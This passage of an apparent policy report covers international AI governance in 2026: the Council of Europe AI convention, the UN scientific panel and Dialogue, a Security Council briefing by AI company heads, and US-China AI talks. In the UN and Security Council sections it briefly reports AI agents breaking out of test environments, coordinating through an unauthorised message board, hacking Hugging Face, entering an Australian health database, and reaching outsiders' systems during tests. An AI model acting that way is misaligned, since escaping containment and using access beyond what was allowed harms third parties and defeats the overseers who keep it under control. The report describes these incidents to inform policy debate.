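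The negotiators took their definition of AI from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023 and was taking part in the talks. The explanatory report attributes this choice to the quality of the OECD experts' work and the benefit of using the same terms in different countries.

### What a party has to do

Most of the convention's duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can meet them with laws it already has. The explanatory report states that the treaty does not create new human rights. Its purpose is to make sure that existing ones still apply when someone uses AI. Among other things, a party must:

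- take measures to protect privacy, equality and democratic processes when public bodies use AI;
- make sure that people can get enough information to challenge an important decision made with AI, and can complain to an authority;
- require developers or users to identify and reduce risks, and to document what they find;
- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights;
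- give an independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance;
- report to the other parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that.

Some of these duties are weaker than they seem. For example, a party must "assess the need" for a ban but can decide against one. If two parties disagree about its meaning, they have to negotiate, because the treaty gives no court power to settle the dispute. A party can also leave with three to four months' notice.

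Article 16 comes closest to the subject of the AI summits. Under it, governments should require testing, "where appropriate", before an AI system is first made available and after significant changes. This requirement could apply to a frontier model, but only for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the duty is weaker if a private company developed the model. The convention also largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so it barely affects what a company does with an unreleased model. Parties must, as appropriate, share information about risks that emerge in research.

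The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations, but the declaration's influence is hard to see in the treaty, which contains nothing about catastrophic harm or loss of human control.

### Signatures and ratifications

The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, when Albania signed (Council of Europe, 2026). They are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other six observer states, including Australia and Mexico, helped negotiate the text but have not signed it.

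Only two signatories have ratified the treaty and so agreed to be bound by it. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first state to ratify, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The organisation's list for November, whose latest entry is from the 9th, has no further ratifications of the treaty.

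The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a state. If three more signatories ratified in December 2026, two of them member states, the treaty would take effect in April 2027.

The United States looks unlikely to ratify the convention. The Biden administration signed it, but the Trump administration has since told the New Delhi summit that it rejects global governance of AI. The other governments weakened the clause on companies largely to keep the United States and its allies in the treaty. So far, none of the five governments that threatened to stay out has ratified the convention, but all five signed it, and Canada, Japan or the UK may still ratify it.

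There are also few declarations on private companies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, listed three in October 2026. Norway will apply the convention's main duties to companies, as will the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. Most other signatories can wait until they ratify to decide.

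The EU's members will not ratify the treaty separately. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the member states concluded that only the EU should become a party, because the treaty overlaps so heavily with EU law. This makes it harder to get the three ratifications needed from Council of Europe members, since 27 of the 46 are not expected to ratify.

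If the EU joins the treaty without its member states, it would have one vote, the same as San Marino, at the meetings where the parties interpret the treaty and propose changes to it. The Commission is to ask for 27 votes when the parties write their rules of procedure, which they must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. If the Commission does not get them, it should propose that the EU's members join the treaty themselves. In either case, each member state may send one representative with the Commission's delegation. The Commission has instructions not to discuss national security.

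## The United Nations: ambassadors, a scientific panel and company heads

The United Nations has 193 member states, while fewer than 60 states took part in the Council of Europe's treaty talks. By France's count, more than 100 UN members had joined none of the main international AI initiatives before 2025.

Each country's permanent representative, an ambassador based in New York, normally speaks and votes for it in the General Assembly. All votes count equally, but Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations. The 15-member Security Council can make decisions that bind all states, though the United States, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto them.

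A large mission has diplomats who specialise in technology, while a small one may have a handful of people covering the entire UN agenda. Many developing countries therefore negotiate through the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 states that often takes joint positions with China.

### The experts who proposed a panel

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology in which they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. An advisory body of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had recommended both in its final report three days earlier. James Manyika, one of the body's two chairs, was a senior executive at Google.

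Drafts of the Compact had contained both ideas for months before the report came out, so the match does not show that the report influenced the Compact. If the advisers shaped the text, they probably did so through their interim report of December 2023 and their contacts with diplomats.

### How the resolution changed

The Compact left the details to later talks. Two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, led those talks as co-facilitators and wrote the drafts. Neither was an AI specialist. Chan was a career diplomat, and Gómez had briefly been Spain's industry minister.

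After months of negotiations (Mishra and Manger, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2025), the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the scientific panel on 26 August 2025, by consensus (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). The UN put several drafts online, so outsiders can compare the fourth draft (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, 2025) with the final text (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025).

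| Subject | Fourth draft, 17 July 2025 | Final text, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments would produce after the second Dialogue | "Negotiations to elaborate a declaration" | "Consultations to agree on common understandings" |
| Role of companies and nonprofits in that text | They could endorse the declaration | Governments take their contributions into account |
| Limit on panel members | Two from the same employer or institution | Two from the same employer or institution, and two of the same nationality |
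| Governments' role in choosing the panel | Appointment by the Assembly | The same, plus "due consideration" for people whom governments nominate |

The first change matters most because a declaration would have been the first text on AI governance from the Dialogue that every government had agreed to. Companies could have signed up to it too. "Common understandings" could still become something similar, but a government that dislikes the idea can now argue that it only agreed to consultations.

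Governments had already narrowed the scope. The United Nations' second draft mentioned only that the Compact itself covered non-military matters. In the third draft, the new resolution did not "touch" military AI, and from the fourth draft on, the text limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The scientists can therefore examine whether a commercial model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but not how an army uses the same model.

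### Who wanted what

The drafts do not show which governments asked for each change. The United States had a motive for removing the declaration. Six days after the fourth draft, the White House complained in its AI Action Plan that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and were open to Chinese influence. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration preferred to set standards by exporting American technology. But other governments may also have disliked a declaration that companies could endorse alongside states. Russia, for example, has since told the Security Council that AI talks should be between governments.

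In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a Chinese-led one on capacity-building, so each country had earlier work to defend. The 2025 resolution cites both earlier resolutions, and the first two topics it sets for the Dialogue are safe, secure and trustworthy systems and gaps in capacity.

The text favors developing countries. It ties the Dialogue to the UN's development goals, mentions access to high-performance computing, and encourages donors to pay for their representatives' travel. The limit on nationality also stops Americans, or any other nationality, from dominating the panel.

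Under the resolution, governments discuss the panel's work with its co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution provides for these discussions instead of the advisory council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed. Governments have no formal power over the panel's wording, so its scientists have more independence than those who write the climate panel's summaries.

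### Choosing the 40 members

Guterres had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to three-year terms. Members serve in a personal capacity. The criteria included expertise in AI or a related field and regional and gender balance. More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, reviewed the candidates.

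The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Six months earlier, the same US administration had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote, possibly because it saw little to gain from being the only country to oppose a weak text. By February it was leaving other international bodies and had just declined to back the International AI Safety Report.

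Panel members do not represent their governments, so Americans could join even though the United States opposed the panel. The American members include Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert.

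Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. This is stricter than the International AI Safety Report's practice of publishing only contributors' employers. However, the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. It excludes UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies, and it invites companies to help fund the panel and the Dialogue as long as their contributions are public.

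The limit of two people per nationality leaves little room on the panel for people who have worked on the most capable models, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The panel can consult outside experts informally, which partly makes up for this.

Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, is one of the panel's two co-chairs. The resolution requires the other to come from a developing country. The panel's annual summary should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a mandate similar to that of Bengio's other report.

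The panel finished its first report in time for the Geneva meeting that summer. In September it published a shorter brief on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief describes how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. About two months after the incident, governments had an account of it from scientists they had appointed, which is fast by UN standards.

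### The first Global Dialogue

Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and said what they expected from the first full meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. That meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside a technology conference run by the International Telecommunication Union. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, both ambassadors in New York, co-chaired it.

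The co-chairs could choose the main topics and write a summary. Their summary, like the British chair's at Bletchley, committed nobody, and the meeting had no mandate to negotiate anything stronger. In the earlier written submissions, governments had put capacity-building first, while most of the groups advising them had not. Tanner and colleagues see a widening divide between the United States and China in that summer's meetings.

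More depends on the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold the consultations that replaced the proposed declaration. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 inhabitants and no frontier developer, but its ambassador will help decide which subjects the United States and China discuss there. The country would have such influence almost nowhere else. The results of the consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue.

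### Four speakers without a vote

The UK held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Bengio briefed a third in September 2025. On 23 September 2026, France, as Council president, convened the first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

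France invited Bengio and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during tests.

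Briefers can speak to the Council, but they cannot vote or propose, amend or block a resolution. Under rule 39 of the Council's procedure, members can invite anyone they consider competent to give them information. The president proposes the speakers, and they take part if nobody objects, as the United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate shows. Their influence depends on whether a government adopts what they say. The president's choice of speakers matters because the Council hears only from those it invites.

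The table summarises their main requests, drawing on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc.

| Briefer | Requests to governments |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licences for frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements that promote AI designed to be safe |
| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about threats |
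| Dario Amodei | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, common tests, and notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces (records of everything an agent did), stronger rules on disclosing incidents, and more use of open-source AI |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, but they disagreed about the companies' responsibility. Bengio rejected the argument, often made by developers, that competition prevents them from slowing down. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council, adding that the companies could slow down if they chose. Altman partly supported him, saying that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Altman also thought companies should not build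 systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Bengio thought the companies had no convincing way to keep such systems safe.

Delangue disagreed with the other two executives about openness. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he warned against science-fiction imagery and fear-based narratives. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it does not show that openness is safer overall, because attackers can also use an unrestricted model.

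Each executive's proposals suited his business. Hugging Face depends on open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification requirements are easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. But Altman and Amodei were also asking governments to restrict their own companies. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

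### The governments' answers

Governments sent officials with very different jobs. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband spoke for the UK. China sent its permanent representative, Fu Cong, and Russia sent a deputy permanent representative. The United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had led its delegation to New Delhi. He was the only one of the five who worked mainly on technology.

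He was also the most opposed to what the briefers wanted. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that he said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global structures. A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. His instructions came from a president who had told the Assembly the day before that he would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so his technical knowledge did not make him more sympathetic to the technical experts.

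Barrot compared AI to the early atomic age and urged governments to write common rules within the UN. Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI but thought each country should set its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account.

Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries. Xinhua reported that he opposed exclusive technology blocs and defended each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers. Both points were aimed at American export controls, although he did not name the United States. He also encouraged open-source AI, which put him closer to Delangue than to Amodei or Altman. Chinese companies are the leading suppliers of open models, so China also has a commercial interest in that position.

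### Did any request reach a government's position?

Several requests have a counterpart in what officials said or did, but the timing usually weakens the case for influence.

- **Incident alerts.** The US treasury secretary had already discussed a notification mechanism with China before the Council met, so the briefers cannot have prompted it that day. Their companies may have raised the idea privately beforehand.
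- **Human control.** Xi Jinping said in Washington the next day that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg notes how closely this echoes the Council's speakers. But China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.
- **Common standards.** Miliband promised that the UK would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. He told the Council that the company heads were right and that governments could not ignore them. This is the clearest sign of a minister using their testimony, though he used it to support a plan that his government was already pursuing.
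- **Testing and verification.** In November, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That is close to what Amodei and Altman had requested. But Guterres speaks for an organisation rather than a state, and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

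The proposals that would cost companies the most got less support. None of the five governments above is reported to have endorsed Bengio's licences or Delangue's mandatory traces at the meeting. Fu also spoke in general terms at another Council debate in November, asking states to use AI responsibly and to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

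The executives may still have helped governments that wanted stronger rules. When people who build frontier AI say it is dangerous, they are harder to accuse of not understanding it than a diplomat who says the same. Miliband made use of this.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Two months before the Council met, China set up its own forum. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. As foreign minister, Wang did not need full powers to sign it.

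The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. Xi presented the organisation as a way to meet the needs of the global south, and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. The organisation's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention no duty to test models and no limit on what developers may build.

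WAICO is independent of the UN, so many observers see it as a rival. China insists it is not one. The founding agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Fu told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel and that more countries were welcome to join WAICO. Guterres attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative, adding that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

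WAICO and the UN can compete even if nobody intends it, because a developing country with few diplomats has to choose where to send them. China can offer training and technology in Shanghai, while the UN's panel and Dialogue depend on existing budgets and voluntary donations. WAICO may also help China within the UN. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO that also had a seat on the Security Council, warned the Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". That supports China's case against export controls, although Pakistan has its own reasons for wanting access to chips and models.

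### Can states without frontier developers make AI safer?

Supporters of the UN process argue that everyone faces the risks of AI, so everyone should help decide what to do about them. Events in 2026 support the claim that the risks are shared. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June. Australia has no frontier developer, but it was still affected and has an obvious interest in rules on reporting such incidents.

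Governments' interest in AI has grown. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

Sceptics are largely right that those speeches cannot stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a dangerous model. Most states have no frontier developer to regulate, and the United States, which has the most important ones, voted against even the scientific panel. A text that most of the world supports can also fail to bind the states that matter. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

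The earlier Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began pressing for it at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote the main drafts. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, other states won promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. Developing countries at the UN are asking for a similar exchange on AI when they put capacity-building first. But they have less to offer, since few of them could build a frontier model. Any such bargain would still depend on the two governments whose companies can build these models.

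## The talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have held at least two rounds of direct talks about the risks of frontier AI. Diplomats and security officials led the first round, in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without an agreement. Finance and trade officials led the second, in New York in September 2026. Within a week, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have not said publicly who will operate the channel.

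### Geneva, May 2024

Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation with the senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy. China's foreign ministry put its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs in charge instead of its arms control department, according to Asia Society. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator took part in supporting roles, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes.

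The two sides met on 14 May and published separate accounts. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and made no plan for a shared project.

Accounts differ on how technical the American team was. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Asia Society says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and blames the use of generalists from the NSC and the diplomatic service.

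Both accounts could be partly right. Center was a historian who knew AI policy well, and he could have brought specialists with him even though his office had no power over American developers. But neither names any specialists. Singer's description of the Chinese team also leaves out the four supporting agencies, which presumably had some knowledge of the technology.

The Geneva channel would probably not have survived the change of president even with a team of engineers. Donald Trump won the election six months after the meeting, his administration showed little interest in resuming the talks, and it closed Center's office in 2025. Asia Society's argument that this generalist staffing was the main reason the channel ended therefore seems too strong.

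The Biden administration reached one understanding with China before leaving office. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the Geneva talks contributed to this.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then, models such as Anthropic's Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale, according to Singer.

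China announced the result first, on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House had not yet made a formal announcement, but Trump and Bessent had both discussed the subject in interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

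Bessent's aim was narrower than the one Guo described, which was to promote both the development and the governance of AI. It also suited the American position, because two governments can agree to keep a model away from criminals without limiting what either builds.

### New York, September 2026

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning AI talks for September, the first under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The talks took place on Sunday 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to the White House. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, at JPMorgan's headquarters. The bank lent them the space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown Manhattan,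 but it took no part in the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Nikkei had reported beforehand that the Americans also intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

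Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China had wanted to discuss these controls more consistently than any other subject, in Geneva and since. Li said only that the talks had been "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, but China did not immediately say whether it accepted the alert proposal.

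Xi came close to the subject of chips when he met Trump on 24 September. He said that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. He also wanted them to continue the AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of the technology. Trump agreed that they should keep talking, because AI concerned the future of humanity.

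### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry issued its own statement the next day. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as one page long and light on details. The table compares what each government said, and also draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

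| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel between the two governments | The same |
| Relation to the trade talks | A separately named dialogue | Part of the trade consultations, according to the commerce ministry |

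The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump had chosen for the federal government. Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted it. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later uses the term only when reporting Trump's words, and in it Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence.

The difference over the trade talks matters more. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A Chinese report of the same briefing adds that Bessent and He held it as the leaders of the two sides. The ministry expected to handle follow-up through the same mechanism. Using the trade mechanism gave the commerce ministry a role in a dialogue that the foreign ministry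 had announced in May.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, that he expected the next summit to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a fuller version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

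It is unclear whether the separate round of AI talks promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the round as due, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

The presidents met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's Chinese-language account names four officials who were with Xi, including He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Bessent was also on the trip. According to this account, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI safety risks and should make sure that AI always remains under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy among the areas for more cooperation. The account does not mention the incident channel or the September dialogue.

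The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could include AI, but neither government has said it will.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting mentions only Xi's general remark about human control, not an agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement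 would work.

Even Bessent's description leaves the scope open. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and then let drones choose their own targets, that would satisfy the last version but not the first. Unless the two governments have settled the wording in private, they could follow different rules and both claim to be keeping the agreement.

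Trump's support for the dialogue also has limits. He rejected global regulation of AI while in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why finance and trade officials lead

None of the four negotiators in New York worked mainly on AI. They led the dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had authorized Bessent to run. Bessent also has a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society. He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, and oversees finance as well as trade talks with the United States.

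Using the trade talks had practical advantages. The New York meeting was their eighth round, so neither side had to set up a new forum or wonder whether the other's negotiator could deliver. Bessent made his proposal on a Sunday, and both governments had announced an agreement by the following Saturday. The more specialised officials who led the American side in Geneva had achieved nothing comparable, although they had less time and the two presidents showed less interest.

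The main drawback is that a tariff dispute could disrupt the AI talks. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to Wu, and its future will probably be decided in Miami. If the truce collapses, the officials in charge of discussing AI incidents will also be fighting over tariffs.

Combining the subjects also makes it tempting to trade one for the other. Before the Beijing summit, Singer warned against a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Greer has ruled out such a deal for now by excluding chips from the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Keeping chips out prevents the safety talks from being used as a bargaining tool, but it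 also removes what China most wanted from them.

### The expertise-authority gap in both capitals

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. Neither government has an institution that can both test frontier models and decide what to do about the results. The table shows which institutions handle the main functions.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and, for nuclear risks, the Energy Department | Several research institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
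| National security | National Security Agency, cybersecurity agency CISA, national cyber director | Ministries of state security and public security, the military |
| Industry and technology policy | Commerce Department, White House science office | Planning commission (NDRC), industry ministry (MIIT), science ministry (MOST) |
| Diplomacy | State Department and, for this dialogue, the Treasury | Foreign ministry, commerce ministry |
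| Access to the leader | Bessent, White House advisers | Cai Qi and other senior party leaders |

Treasury Secretary Bessent has the president's trust but only a small staff, and his department has not traditionally had a major role in AI. He would have to borrow expertise from CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. He has disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played down the disagreement after Shenzhen. The National Security Agency has more influence and deep expertise in cyberattacks, but an intelligence agency would be an awkward partner for China.

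The Energy Department could be easier to involve. Since April 2024 it has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Asia Society thinks nuclear and radiological weapons might be the best first subject for technical exchanges, because neither government wants the knowledge to spread. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss while the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure, but Bessent's incident channel will probably have to deal with them from the start.

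The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers generative AI services and requires security assessments of the large models behind them, which gives it a power over releases that CAISI lacks. But the CAC's main concern is online content, and China has no agency whose job is to judge whether a frontier model could help build a weapon or escape human control. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's standards committee, published in September 2025, does cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

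He Lifeng has influence in the planning commission but does not run the bodies that would have to carry out an AI agreement. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy. Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who represented China at the Paris summit, oversees industry. The military follows AI research through its own system. Cai Qi may be the most useful person for the Americans to have met in Shenzhen. He is close to Xi and sits on the party commission above the CAC, so warnings about AI are likely to reach the leadership through him.

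The two countries' technical bodies also have different roles. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that introduced itself around the time of the Paris summit, does not test models, though several of its member institutions do. It is unclear which Chinese government tester CAISI would contact to compare results.

Even well-matched testers could run into political trouble. Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a model properly without access to it, and officials in Washington may see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Singer suggests a narrower exchange in which the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialist knowledge about biology that could increase the risk.

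The lack of expertise did not stop the two governments from agreeing on a channel, but Asia Society argues persuasively that it could keep an agreement from lasting. A government can promise to pass on a warning without knowing how to test a model. Expertise matters more when officials have to decide what deserves a warning, or whether the other side has kept a promise.

### The White House AI post

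A White House adviser on AI could coordinate the American agencies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held that position until March 2026, when he reached the 130-day limit for special government employees, who can keep outside jobs. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Asia Society hoped his successor would connect the government with industry and be an obvious contact for foreign negotiators.

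The post was vacant during the Beijing summit and the New York talks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has held it since October 2026. He previously regulated companies as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets, but he is not an AI specialist.

Clayton's role in the talks with China is unclear. Bessent still appears to be in charge, since he gave the speech before the Shenzhen summit and the account of the military understanding afterwards. Clayton's intelligence role could help the government work out whether an incident was an accident or an attack, but it could also make Chinese officials less willing to share information with him.

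### Who advises the negotiators

The heads of many of the largest American companies joined part of the talks between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May, according to a White House statement quoted by Fox News. Their presence does not show that they gave advice on AI safety, since the talks also covered Chinese purchases of American farm products and companies had plenty of commercial reasons to attend.

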